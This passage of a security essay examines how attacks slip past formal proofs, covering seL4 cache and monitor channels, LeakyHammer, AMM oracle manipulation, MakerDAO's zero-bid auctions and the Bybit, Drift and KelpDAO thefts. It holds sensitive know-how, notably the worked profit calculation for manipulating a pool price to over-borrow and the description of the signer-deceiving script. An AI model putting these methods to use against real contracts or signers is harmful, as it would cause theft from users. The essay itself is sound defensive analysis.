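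Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel in seL4, according to Murray and van Oorschot. The leak was on ARMv6, the platform for which the developers had verified the kernel, not on a new processor.

The side channel ran through the exclusive monitor, a small record inside the processor that helps programs share memory without overwriting each other's work. One instruction reads a location and sets the monitor. Another writes to a location only if the monitor is still set, and reports whether the write happened. The kernel didn't use the monitor, so the hardware model left it out, and the kernel didn't clear it when switching between programs. A program could in principle send one bit by setting the monitor or leaving it alone, and the next program could read the bit by attempting a write.

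The processor's manual describes the monitor, so finding this did not require testing a chip. Murray and van Oorschot think that a manual audit of a formal model of the instruction set "might well have" found it. An auditor would list all the state that an ordinary program can both affect and observe, then cross off whatever the kernel saves or clears on each switch. Anything left is a possible channel. Khakpour and colleagues' model of a later Arm processor already included the monitor, so comparing the two models would also have exposed the omission.

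The seL4 developers used a more thorough method than an audit. They proved a confidentiality property over an existing model of the Arm instruction set, which its creators had tested against real processors. Forgotten state would have blocked the proof, so completing it gave the developers more confidence that they had missed nothing else. Murray and van Oorschot describe this as using proof to explore the hardware description.

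The people who described the leak so precisely did not look for it on the platform they were using. Their mistake is encouraging for anyone who wants to find such gaps systematically, because they already had the general idea and only had to search a finite list, a tedious job that computers do well.

The method can find only what the description contains. An instruction-set description defines the result of each instruction but omits almost everything about the machinery that makes processors fast. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate this with Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Their example is a few lines of code that read an entry of an array only if the index is within range. Someone could model the code together with the cache and prove that it affects only the parts of the cache belonging to its own variables. But many modern processors guess the outcome of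 the range test and start the read early. If the guess is wrong, they throw away the result, but the read has already changed the cache. Designers can now add this guessing to their models, but Murray and van Oorschot point out that there is no guarantee they won't have to add some other exotic feature next year.

### Measuring what the proof leaves out

Nobody could prove anything about timing on seL4, so Cock and colleagues measured it, collecting 2,000 hours of observations. In their main experiment, two programs that the kernel was supposed to isolate took turns on one processor. The sender displaced a chosen number of cache lines by using that much of its own memory. The receiver then counted how many of its own lines it could touch before the scheduler's next tick. The more lines the sender had displaced, the fewer the receiver could touch. On the Exynos4412, an Arm chip, the receiver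 touched about 20,000 lines when the sender had displaced 8,000.

They repeated this 1,000 times for each possible input to find how likely each count was for each message. They used these probabilities to calculate that the channel could carry 2,400 bits per second.

The usual defence is cache colouring, in which the kernel chooses each program's physical memory so that different programs use different parts of the large cache and can't displace each other's lines. Cock and colleagues applied it and also flushed the small caches on every switch between programs. About 25 bits per second still leaked, enough in theory to reveal a 1,024-bit encryption key in a little over 40 seconds. Sampling error can make even a closed channel appear to leak, but they estimated this effect at no more than about 15 bits per second for their data.

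They also found a timing channel that nobody had described before. On recent Arm processors, a program could read the processor's instruction counter, use the scheduler's tick as its clock, and receive 1,100 bits per second. A kernel can close this channel by giving each program its own virtual counter. More broadly, they found that the defences had worked very well a few processor generations earlier but had since weakened, because newer chips handle events less precisely.

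These measurements are twelve years old and cover a handful of chips, so the exact rates mean little today. But they show that someone had to run an experiment to discover that 25 bits per second remained, because nobody could have learned this from the kernel's source code or the processor manual.

### Proving that timing reveals nothing

The seL4 researchers have since tried to make proofs about timing possible. They call the goal time protection, by analogy with the memory protection that keeps programs out of each other's data. According to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, the kernel must either give each program its own part of any hardware state that affects speed or reset that state every time it switches programs. After a reset, it must wait until a fixed time, late enough to allow for the slowest possible switch, before starting the next program. Without the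 wait, the length of the reset would reveal what the previous program had been doing.

Colouring divides the large caches, but the small caches and the processor's prediction tables are too small to divide, so the kernel needs instructions to reset them. All the x86 and Arm processors that Qian Ge tested for a 2019 thesis lacked instructions for resetting much of this state, and some also had no way to switch off the features that use it. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* therefore calls complete protection "not possible on present hardware".

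The group has responded with a new contract between hardware and software that lists what a processor must provide. Collaborators at ETH Zurich have built an experimental processor to meet it, using the open instruction set RISC-V. One new instruction resets all the state in the processor core and waits until a set time. The large cache can be divided into partitions of different sizes that the kernel can flush one by one. PlanV, a Munich company, is to verify that the hardware carries out the new instruction correctly.

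The proof treats time protection as a matter of which state the kernel touches and resets, so it needs no clock in the model and can build on the existing proofs. But any memory address the kernel touches while serving one program may leave a trace in the cache that affects how fast the next program runs, so the proof has to show that the kernel touches only permitted addresses. Sison (2026), in the September talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, describes what went wrong with the first attempt, which kept a running record of touched addresses. Many of the old proofs depended on certain operations changing nothing, and those operations now changed the record. This caused more than 685 breakages, on top of those the team had already fixed.

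The current version fixes the permitted addresses in advance and requires that the kernel's references never point outside them. As of September, the team was still proving this for the abstract specification and had begun extending the proof to the C code. Progress has been slow partly because Trustworthy Systems put the project on hold when an Australian grant ran out. It restarted the project in 2025 with funds from Germany's Cyberagentur.

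The group is also discovering new leaks. Suppose one program may send data to another through shared memory, but must learn nothing in return. Even if the receiver only reads, its reads can displace cache lines, and the sender can notice the resulting delays. Copying the data between separate regions closes this channel but adds roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page. A method with less overhead, which pushes old lines out of the cache by loading new ones, still leaked when the shared region was large. Sison adds that nobody could verify that method without knowing how the cache chooses which line to evict, which manufacturers would be reluctant to publish.

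### A defence against Rowhammer that leaks

New hardware can also open new channels. The latest memory standard includes a defence against Rowhammer that counts how often each row is opened. When a program opens a row too often, the chip gives the neighbouring rows an extra refresh, during which part of the memory is unavailable. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues, 2025) showed that two programs can use these delays to communicate, in an attack called LeakyHammer.

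The RowHammer defence creates a covert channel because one program can trigger the extra refreshes whenever it likes, by opening rows often enough, and another can easily detect the delay. With per-row counting, the delay is about 1,400 nanoseconds. The sender provokes a refresh to signal a 1 and holds back to signal a 0, while the receiver times its own reads. The two programs share a region of the memory chips but no data.

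Bostancı and colleagues measured the result as channel capacity, which discounts the raw rate R for errors. If a fraction e of the bits arrive wrong:

- Capacity = R × (1 − H(e))
- H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

A channel's capacity is about 53% of its raw rate when one bit in ten is wrong, and zero when half are wrong, because the received bits then carry no information. By this measure, per-row counting gave a channel of 38.6 kilobits per second. An older scheme in the same standard, which periodically sets aside time for extra refreshes, gave one of 48.6 kilobits per second. Even the slower channel could carry a 1,024-bit key in about 27 milliseconds.

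The attack also works without a cooperating sender. A web browser's memory accesses set off refreshes in a pattern that varies from site to site, and Bostancı and colleagues trained ordinary machine-learning models to recognise which site was loading.

All of these results come from a detailed simulation, because per-row counting is an optional feature of the standard. Real systems may leak more slowly, but the leak exists because the defence is designed to react to what programs do. Refreshing at a fixed rate regardless of activity removes the leak. It reduces performance by an average of 7% on memory that tolerates about 1,000 row openings, and by much more as chips become more fragile. Randomising the counters' starting values reduces performance less on very fragile memory, but it cuts the channel's capacity by only 86%.

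The attack did not target a verified system, but the result bears on time protection. Row counters are shared state outside the processor, so a kernel that reset the processor and divided the caches would probably leave this channel open. Murray and van Oorschot mention that another protective measure, the scheduler introduced to make seL4's storage-channel proof possible, may have introduced timing channels.

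### Where intentions come in

Finding these leaks took different amounts of physical knowledge. The exclusive monitor attack required only the manual and patience, so it barely qualifies as physical if we count the manual as part of the published design. The cache attack on the hypervisor began with documented behaviour but needed testing to become practical. Only measurement revealed the residual leak on seL4. LeakyHammer came from asking what else the refreshes in a published standard would affect.

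Researchers use intentions to classify leaks. Cock and colleagues call a leak a covert channel if the sender leaks on purpose, and a side channel if the leak is accidental. But the hardware is the same in both cases. A deliberate sender can encode its message efficiently, so researchers can write one to find the most that a channel could carry, without a theory of why anyone would run it.

As with Rowhammer and the faulty RSA signatures, choosing page tables and keys as targets required no insight into anyone's aims. Recognising websites comes closer to human concerns, since an attacker would only bother if somebody cared which pages a person reads. But the attack itself uses models trained on recordings of pages loading, and it requires no knowledge of the reader.

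A covert channel needs a hostile program that already has access to the secret. An attacker might have to trick somebody into installing it, which would take knowledge of how people think. But a confidentiality proof already assumes the hostile program is there, so a person looking for gaps in the proof can assume it too. Trustworthy Systems considers this assumption realistic because phone apps, browser plugins and old software on mainstream operating systems routinely handle confidential data, and Spectre showed that an attacker can make even code that isn't malicious leak.

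## Price manipulation and auctions without bidders

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code, which is hard to change after release. This is partly why developers on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for such programs, adopted formal verification early. MakerDAO's *MCD Bug Bounty Announcement and Security Roadmap Update* (2019) calls the practice "somewhat standard" there.

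An attacker can steal from a smart contract without disturbing a chip or timing a cache. The code is public, and its most important inputs are often prices and bids, which anyone with enough money can change.

### Doubling a price

A lending contract on a blockchain requires each borrower to put up collateral worth more than the loan, so that it can sell the collateral if the borrower doesn't repay. To value the collateral, the contract reads the asset's price from a source called a price oracle. Some oracles relay prices from ordinary exchanges, while others take them from an exchange that is itself a smart contract.

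Many of these exchanges use a constant-product rule. The contract holds a pool of x units of one asset and y units of another. Anybody may add some of one asset and take out some of the other, as long as x · y stays the same. The price of the first asset in units of the second is y/x, so buying an asset makes it scarcer in the pool and raises its price. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) gives the payment needed to multiply the price by r as y(√r − 1).

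Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) and 2,000,000 dollars. One ETH costs 2,000 dollars in the pool and on every other market, and the pool charges no fees. A lender values ETH at the pool's price and lends 75% of the value of any ETH pledged to it.

1. The attacker pays 828,427 dollars into the pool, which then holds 2,828,427. To keep k the same, the pool must be left with 707.1 ETH, so the attacker receives 292.9. The price is now 4,000 dollars.
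2. The attacker pledges the 292.9 ETH. The lender values each at 4,000 dollars, lends 3,000 against it, and pays out 878,680 dollars in all.
3. The attacker never repays the loan, and keeps a profit of about 50,250 dollars.

The lender is left with ETH worth 585,786 dollars, so it has lost 292,893 dollars. Most of that loss doesn't reach the attacker, who paid the pool an average of 2,828 dollars per coin for ETH worth 2,000. The total overpayment, 242,641 dollars, goes to whoever sells ETH to the pool while its price is still too high.

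If the lender lends a fraction c of the collateral's value, the attacker's profit is y(√r − 1)(c√r − 1). This is positive only when r exceeds 1/c², so when c is 75% the attacker has to raise the price by at least 78%. Quadrupling the price would cost 2 million dollars and earn a profit of 1 million, provided the lender had 3 million to lend.

An attacker who already owns other ETH can do better, because those coins also bring 3,000 dollars each while the price is high. The attacker can then sell the 292.9 ETH back to the pool and recover the whole 828,427 dollars, if nobody else trades in between. A contract can prevent such trades by carrying out all these steps in a single transaction. It can also borrow the starting money through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within the same transaction.

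Suppose someone had proved that the lender never lends more than 75% of the value of its collateral. In the model, "value" would mean the number of coins times the reported price, and the theorem would hold throughout the attack. The attack violates the assumption that the coins would sell for roughly the reported price.

To design the attack, the attacker had to know:

- the pool's rule and its reserves
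- which price the lender reads, and when it reads it
- what fraction the lender lends, and how much money it has
- what ETH sells for elsewhere

This list consists of knowledge about payoffs, not about anyone's thoughts, and a program could search for the most profitable trade. The price elsewhere depends on what buyers want, but the attacker can look it up without knowing their reasons. That price is still essential, because someone who knew only the code would see a loan of 3,000 dollars against collateral of 4,000 and find nothing wrong.

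### What MakerDAO had verified

MakerDAO is a lending system on Ethereum that issues DAI, a coin meant to stay worth one dollar. A borrower locks up ETH in a "vault" and receives newly created DAI. In early 2020 the ETH had to be worth at least 150% of the debt. If its value fell below that, anyone could call a function that seized the ETH and put it up for auction in lots of up to 50 ETH. The auction was supposed to bring in enough DAI to cancel the debt.

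Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, describes how an auction ran. Bidders, called keepers, first offered rising amounts of DAI until a bid covered the debt plus a 13% penalty. They then competed by offering to accept less ETH for that sum, and the leftover ETH went back to the vault's owner. An auction closed once ten minutes passed without a better bid. Most keepers were bots, run by people hoping to resell the ETH at a profit.

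The developers first verified the contract at the centre of the system. Andy Milenius, then MakerDAO's chief technology officer, announced this work as the first formal verification of a major blockchain application. In July 2019, MakerDAO reported that verification of several more parts, including the auction contracts, was "largely completed". Its *MCD Security Roadmap Update* (October 2019) reports that verification was done for the core contracts and in its final stage for the peripheral ones. The system launched in November.

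So the verification did include the auction contracts, though "largely completed" does not mean that every proof was finished. The proofs also may not have matched the released code exactly. A security review, Trail of Bits' *MC Dai* (2019), found in August that the repository of proofs was out of sync with the project's other repositories. A separate, higher-level model of the system also covers all three kinds of auction that MakerDAO used, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms.

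Each proof covers one function. One example in DappHub's *k-dss*, the repository that holds the proofs, is a function that cancels DAI against bad debt. The specification requires the function to reduce four recorded balances by the same amount if the caller has permission and no balance goes out of range. Otherwise, it must fail and change nothing. A proof tool checks both cases against every possible path through the compiled code.

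MakerDAO warned in its July announcement that verification can't catch errors in the contracts' logic or look beyond a single transaction. In its instructions to auditors, it left them several topics that the proofs didn't cover, including denial of service, front-running (getting a transaction in ahead of somebody else's) and "incentive reasoning". Trail of Bits found that attackers could exploit the order of transactions in auctions, but rated the problem low severity.

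The system's safety depended on an argument with one unproved step:

- The auction sells the ETH to the best bidder. (The proofs were about this.)
- Keepers will bid close to the market price, because anything less leaves a profit for a rival. (Nobody had proved this.)
- So the auctions will raise enough DAI to cover the debts.

### 12 March 2020

On 12 March 2020, during the market panic over COVID-19, the price of ETH fell 43%, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. Ethereum can process only a limited number of transactions at a time, so users compete for space by offering fees, known as gas. So many people were trying to sell or rescue their loans that the average fee rose more than sixfold over the day.

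MakerDAO's price oracle depended on the same network. Its updates got stuck behind other transactions, and at one point it reported 166 dollars when the real price was about 130. When an update finally got through, the reported price fell by more than 20% at once, and a large number of vaults dropped below the 150% limit. Some owners had software to top up their collateral automatically, but it relied on the reported price and had no time to act. Kjaeer counted 4,574 liquidations that week. No other week in his data, about a year's worth, had more than 200.

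Somebody, probably running a bot, then began bidding zero DAI and paying high fees to make sure the bids got through. Others copied this. When nobody outbid them for ten minutes, they collected the ETH. The research group Whiterabbit found that 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations (36.6%) ended with a winning bid of zero, for a total loss of $8.325 million (Cryptonewz, 2020). ForkLog, citing the same research, describes winners who paid a fraction of one DAI for as much as 50 ETH.

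Kjaeer's count is slightly different, with 4,094 auctions over 12 and 13 March. Of these, 1,210 (about 30%) raised enough to cover the debt, compared with 97% before the crash. If we combine the two sets of figures, roughly another third of the auctions must have raised some money but not enough to cover the debt.

With ETH at 130 dollars, a lot of 50 ETH was worth 6,500 dollars. A rival who bid 1,000 could have made several thousand dollars within minutes, even after paying a high fee. There seem to be three reasons why so few rivals bid.

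Many keepers tried to bid and failed. Their bots offered ordinary fees and often didn't check whether a bid had gone through. Ethereum also numbers each account's transactions and processes them in order, so after the network dropped a bid whose fee was too low, some miners couldn't accept a later bid with a higher fee from the same bot. MakerDAO's own keeper software had no proper strategy for setting fees.

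Other keepers ran out of DAI because a bid ties up the bidder's DAI until somebody outbids them or the auction ends, and the keepers couldn't sell their ETH for more DAI fast enough.

The rest chose not to bid. Cryptonewz mentions a bidder who paid 170 DAI per ETH and sold at 130 two hours later. With prices falling that quickly, a bid near the current price could easily lose money, but that risk doesn't explain why nobody bid 1,000 dollars for a lot worth 6,500.

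The congestion may also have been partly deliberate. Kjaeer summarises an analysis suggesting that attackers flooded the network's queue of pending transactions with useless ones and replaced some of them more than 20 times a minute. The useless transactions' fees were too low for quick processing but high enough that miners didn't drop them. This overloaded some of the network's computers and misled software that estimated the right fee from the queue. Kjaeer didn't test this account and presents it only as a possibility.

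The zero bids left about $4.5 million worth of DAI without collateral. MakerDAO covered the gap by creating and selling new MKR, the system's voting token. The Block (2020) reported 33 completed sales by the day after they began. Vault owners lost the ETH that a working auction would have returned to them. One owner should have received about 74 ETH and got none. In September, The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reported that the owners would not be compensated.

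### What the zero bidders had to know

The contracts accepted the zero bids because the rules allowed them. As far as anyone has reported, every function met its specification. This makes the case less clear-cut than the lender example, where the theorem is about value and the symbol for price stops matching the real price. At MakerDAO, the function-level proofs didn't establish the property that failed, which was that enough ETH would back every DAI. The attack escaped verification only in the loose sense that people had relied on verified auctions to keep the coin backed.

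A zero bidder needed payoff knowledge and hardly anything else. The auction rules, the market price and the fees were all public. A failed bid of zero cost only the transaction fee, so the bidder could try without predicting whether rivals would stay away. If somebody did flood the network on purpose, that person also had to know how the keepers' bots chose their fees. This is knowledge of software, and an observer could get it by watching the bots.

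Someone who knew nothing about incentives could still have noticed the weakness by asking what happens if only one bid arrives within ten minutes. Under the code, that bid wins, whatever its size. Knowledge of incentives presumably made this seem harmless, because designers who expect people to chase profits won't expect a lot worth 6,500 dollars to sell for nothing. The designers were right that keepers wanted profits, but many keepers couldn't pursue them that day.

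MakerDAO soon voted to lengthen the auctions to six hours and allow larger lots. Longer auctions tie up bidders' DAI for longer, so in August MakerDAO also limited how much debt could be up for auction at once. All 356 auctions that Kjaeer recorded between 17 March and 17 November covered their debts, but no week in that period had nearly as many liquidations as the crash.

### Oracle attacks on verified contracts

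I don't know of a confirmed case of a real oracle attack on a lender with verified contracts to set beside the worked example, though one may well exist. Deng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations*, name four systems that were attacked through oracle manipulation (dForce, Warp, Euler and xToken), but they don't report whether anyone had verified the contracts beforehand.

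*Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (2022) describes the closest documented case, a flaw in an early version of Dexter, which is a constant-product exchange on the Tezos blockchain. Dexter's developers had a proof that each operation did what its specification required (functional correctness), but the contract had a bug that would have let an attacker manipulate the exchange rate for profit.

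On such an exchange, splitting a trade into several smaller ones should never pay better than making it all at once. A proof that covers one operation at a time can't establish this, because the property concerns a sequence of calls. MakerDAO had warned of a similar limit in its own proofs. Finding the Dexter bug took a test that ran whole sequences of calls and looked for a gain. The tester had to know that a trader shouldn't gain by splitting a trade, but didn't need to know anything about particular traders.

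### A theorem about the cost of moving a price

A designer can include payoffs in the proof. Dave, Britten and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Verification of Smart Contracts through Verified Compilation*, wrote an exchange modelled on Uniswap, a widely used constant-product exchange, and proved a minimum cost for moving its price. They took the mathematics from earlier work by Angeris and colleagues, checked it in the proof assistant Coq, and connected it to the code that runs on Ethereum, including how that code rounds numbers.

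Let ε be the rise in price as a fraction, so that doubling the price means ε = 1, and let R be the exchange's reserve of the currency in which the attacker counts the cost. If the trade goes through, at least one of these is true:

- cost ≥ 0.05 × R × √ε
- cost ≥ (1/48) × R × ε²

For the pool in the example, R is 2,000,000 dollars. Doubling the price makes the first bound 100,000 dollars and the second 41,667 dollars. The theorem guarantees only that one of them holds, so the guaranteed minimum cost is the smaller figure. Müller and colleagues give an exact formula for a pool without fees, R(√r + 1/√r − 2), which gives 242,641 dollars. This matches the attacker's overpayment in the example and is almost six times the guaranteed minimum.

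A minimum cost makes a lender safe only if the attacker can't gain more than that somewhere else. In the example, the attacker overpaid the pool by 242,641 dollars but took 292,893 from the lender, so the attack was profitable even though the theorem was true. To rule out such attacks, a designer would also have to limit what the attacker can gain from this lender and from every other contract or bet that depends on the same price. The designer must also assume that no attacker is willing to lose money, which isn't true of vandals.

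The cost also disappears if the attacker can sell the ETH back to the pool before anybody else trades. A lender can prevent this by averaging the price over some period, so that the attacker has to keep the price wrong for longer. Müller and colleagues outline how to include this waiting time in their cost. While the attacker waits, arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price differences between markets) should sell to the pool and push its price back down. The defence therefore depends on arbitrageurs getting their transactions through in time, which the keepers failed to do in March 2020.

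Designers can also combine the prices of several pools, but the safest way to combine them depends on how far an attacker wants to move the combined price. Once a pool's price has tripled, each further increase costs less than the one before. Suppose a lender averages the prices of two pools like the one in the example. Doubling the average costs an attacker 485,281 dollars if they double both prices, and 618,802 dollars if they triple one and leave the other alone. Multiplying the average by five costs 2,733,126 dollars if they multiply both prices by five, but 2,666,667 dollars if they multiply one by nine and leave the other alone.

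### Assuming that the price is wrong

OVer, a tool by Deng and colleagues, analyzes a contract's code and extracts the formula for its safety check. It then assumes that every price the contract reads may be wrong by up to a fraction δ of the true price, in either direction, without modeling who might distort the price or why. A solver computes how large δ can be before the check allows an unsafe loan, or how much of the safety margin is left at a given δ.

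Suppose a version of Compound, a large lending system, lends up to 70% of the value of collateral, and prices can be wrong by 10%. In the worst case, the contract overvalues the collateral by 10% and undervalues the asset it lends by 10%. A loan that appears to be worth 70% of the collateral is then actually worth 0.7 × 1.1/0.9, or about 86%. The margin disappears when the price error δ reaches about 17%.

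Deng and colleagues compared such limits with recorded price movements on some of the most volatile days for ETH between June 2020 and September 2022. They estimated the error from the price change between successive updates, or over about half an hour. Errors reached 14% for Chainlink, a service that relays outside prices, and 42% for Uniswap. Aave, another large lender, could tolerate an error of up to 8%. In six of the seven systems they assessed this way, the safety margin was too small at least some of the time. Their method can't separate attacks from ordinary market turbulence, but a loan with too little collateral is unsafe in both cases.

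They also tested MakerDAO's practice of delaying each new price by an hour. The delay gives people time to notice a manipulated price, but it makes every genuine price an hour old. In one case it reduced the error from 12.6% to 7.8%. In another period it raised the largest error from 3.3% to 15.3%.

OVer's approach requires an assumption about how wrong the price can be, but not about motives or money. Past records can suggest a limit for errors caused by delays, but they are a poor guide to what a rich attacker could do. To estimate that, a designer has to consider the cost of moving the price. The solver can also run out of time, as it did on Compound when an account held two assets and prices could be wrong by 10%.

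The two approaches can disagree about the same lender. In the example, the lender starts to lose money once the reported price is more than a third too high, but an attacker who pledges only ETH from the pool profits only when it is more than 78% too high. A designer reasoning from that attacker's payoffs would call any error below 78% safe, while OVer would reject any error above a third. OVer's answer is better here. An argument from payoffs must cover every way to make money, and this one leaves out an attacker with enough ETH from elsewhere, who can profit from errors between a third and 78%.

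Assuming the worst about keepers doesn't help with an auction, because they might not bid, and then the auction can't raise any money. A verified kernel can keep programs apart without their cooperation, but a lender needs somebody to buy the collateral, so any proof that the lender will recover its money has to assume something about buyers.

ChainSecurity's *Liquidations 2.0*, an audit of MakerDAO's later auction design, describes a switch to Dutch auctions, in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Buyers can pay with a flash loan, so they no longer need to hold DAI beforehand. The system still depends on competition, because a lone buyer could wait for the price to fall.

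## Deceived signers and compromised operators

A smart contract that holds a company's money uses digital signatures to identify who may move it. A principal is a person, key or machine whose signed statements a system accepts. The contract can check that a signature is genuine, but not what the signer believed when signing.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars' worth of ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then. The FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The ether was in a cold wallet, whose keys are kept offline, and Bybit's staff periodically used it to top up an online wallet. The cold wallet was a smart contract made by the company Safe, and it carried out a transaction only after three of Bybit's authorised signers had signed.

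### The verified version and Bybit's version

Runtime Verification, a firm that specialises in formal proofs, verified version 1.0.0 of the contract. The developers then fixed the critical problems it had found, according to Safe's *Formal Verification Results*. But Bybit used version 1.1.1, according to a statement by the security firm SlowMist reported in ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog* (2025). A blockchain trace in Cryptomedication's *Analysis of the Bybit Hack* supports this. It shows the address of the code the wallet ran before the theft, and that address matches the one that Ecosyste.ms' *Gnosis Safe Factories* gives for version 1.1.1.

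Auditors had reviewed the changes in that version, but Safe applies the label "formal verification" only to 1.0.0 among its early releases. Another firm finished verifying version 1.5.0 five weeks before the theft (Certora, *Safe v1.5.0*, 2025). So, strictly speaking, the theft did not escape a proof about the code Bybit was running.

A proof about that code would probably still have held during the theft. 23pds and Thinking write in *The truth behind the theft of nearly 1.5 billion* that, according to Safe, outside researchers found no flaw in its contracts. A proof could show that no transaction goes through without three valid signatures, and the thieves had three. The theft violated the assumption that signers know which transaction they are signing.

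### From a stock simulator to the wallet

The thieves first targeted one of Safe's developers, who on 4 February downloaded a project whose name suggested a stock-investment simulator, according to Safe's account in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The project gave the attackers control of the developer's computer. Somebody had probably persuaded the developer to download it, but Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, which reconstructs the intrusion, lists the details of that approach as unknown.

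The developer had access to Safe's account with Amazon's cloud service. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that using the account required multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity) every 12 hours. The attackers bypassed this check by stealing session tokens, which the service issues after a successful login so that the user needn't log in again for each action. Because the tokens expired, the attackers had to keep to the developer's working hours.

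They spent nearly two weeks exploring the account. On 19 February they altered a script on the web page where Safe's customers prepare and sign transactions. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, took the script apart. For other customers the page worked normally. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the script did the following:

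1. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer had requested.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key and produces the signature.
3. It attached the new signature to the saved copy and passed them on together.

The remaining signers therefore probably saw the original transfer on their own screens. Once the attackers had three signatures on the substitute, they submitted it themselves, as anyone holding the signatures could. About two minutes after the theft, they removed the script.

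The substitute worked because a Safe wallet can make a delegate call, which runs another contract's code and lets that code change the wallet's own storage. Bybit's wallet contained very little code of its own. It stored the address of another contract and ran the code it found there. The thieves' contract had a function called "transfer", the usual name for a function that moves tokens, but this one instead overwrote the stored address with one of theirs. The wallet then ran their code, which let them empty it.

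A more ambitious theorem might have exposed the danger. A verifier could try to prove that the stored address never changes without an official upgrade. The proof would fail for a contract that allows any signed delegate call, unless the verifier assumed that such calls don't change the address. Safe's developers ran checks of this kind on later versions. Their change log, as recorded by Coveralls, includes a rule about the stored address and, in a separate entry, "an optimistic assumption about DELEGATECALL". Anyone reading that entry would know where to look, as Klein said of the assumptions behind seL4.

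### What the signers could have noticed

The hardware wallets received the real transaction, so a signer who compared the device with the page had a chance, though a poor one, of catching the fraud. Rivas and colleagues put the two requests side by side as a typical device would display them. The most important difference was in a field called "operation", which had changed from 0 to 1 to indicate a delegate call. Most of the rest was a long string of digits that nobody can read unaided. Some devices can't display even that much, so their owners have to approve the transaction without seeing its details.

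A careful signer might also have thought the 1 was legitimate, because Bybit had made a legitimate delegate call on 14 January. Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis says in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM) that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device.

Some steps of the theft required knowledge of minds, and others were ordinary engineering:

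| Step | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Getting a developer to run the simulator | Minds: what a developer would open |
| Using the stolen session tokens | Engineering, plus the developer's working hours |
| Altering the page for one customer | Engineering |
| Getting three signatures on the substitute | Minds: that signers would trust the page and not check their devices |
| Replacing the wallet's code | Engineering |
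| Keeping the money | Payoffs: which transfers nobody can reverse or freeze |

According to Ackee Blockchain's *A Safe native solution to the Bybit hack*, the attackers probably found out beforehand that Bybit's signers didn't properly check what they were signing. They could also have guessed, but that would have put weeks of work at risk, because one alert signer could have exposed the operation. MakerDAO's zero bidders had much less to lose from guessing wrong.

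Anyone can see from the design that the wallet depends on the signers and that the signers depend on what the page shows them. Exploiting this weakness was harder than noticing it because it required understanding how people treat a familiar screen, so the theft belongs with the attacks that need knowledge of how people think.

Unlike Herley's password thieves, the Bybit thieves didn't need a money mule, because nobody could reverse the transfer. By 20 March they had converted 86% of the ether to bitcoin, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. But laundering is expensive, and the North Korean government will have received far less than 1.5 billion dollars.

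### Drift: signatures kept for later

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. Five people on its Security Council held signing keys, and any two of them could take administrative control. According to BlockSec, the attackers used phishing or misleading requests to get two of them to sign harmful transactions in advance.

A Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely, so the attackers could collect signatures and wait. Blockaid's *285M Gone*, which promotes the company's transaction-checking product, adds that Drift had moved to a new council arrangement around 27 March, with no delay between approval and execution. Once in control, the attackers registered their own token as collateral, inflated its oracle price, loosened withdrawal limits and drained real assets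 through Drift's lending system. The last part resembles the attack on a lender's price oracle, except that these attackers could change the rules and didn't have to buy a price movement.

How the attackers reached the signers is less certain. In its preliminary investigation, Drift described people who posed as a quantitative trading firm and sought out its contributors at conferences over six months, starting in autumn 2025. ForkLog lists three suspected routes onto contributors' computers: a copied code repository, a fake wallet app, and a flaw that ran hidden code when someone opened a file in an editor. Drift had not confirmed any of them, and confirmation would not establish what the two signers thought they were signing.

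### KelpDAO: a genuine key and false data

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which people can move between blockchains over a bridge. The bridge held tokens on Ethereum and released them when it received a valid message from another chain. Blockchains can't read one another, so the bridge relied on a verifier, an outside service that monitors the other chain and signs a statement of what happened there. On 18 April 2026, the verifier signed a statement reporting a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

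LayerZero Labs ran the verifier, and its *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) explains how this happened. Investigators found no sign that anyone had stolen the signing keys. The attackers, whom investigators also linked to TraderTraitor, began on 6 March by persuading one of the company's developers to copy a malicious code repository, which gave them the developer's session keys. The company required multi-factor authentication at the time, and its security software did not detect the malware.

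The attackers then altered the running software on two servers that reported the other chain's activity to the verifier. These servers sent false answers to the verifier and correct ones to the company's monitoring tools. The verifier also queried outside servers, so on the day of the theft the attackers flooded those with traffic until the verifier fell back on the two they controlled. About an hour later, the verifier signed the false statement with its genuine key.

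No person had to approve the transaction that caused the loss, so there was no human signer to deceive. The developer is the only person the attackers are known to have tricked, and the rest of the attack was technical. LayerZero Labs acknowledges that the signing service was designed on the assumption that its data sources were trustworthy.

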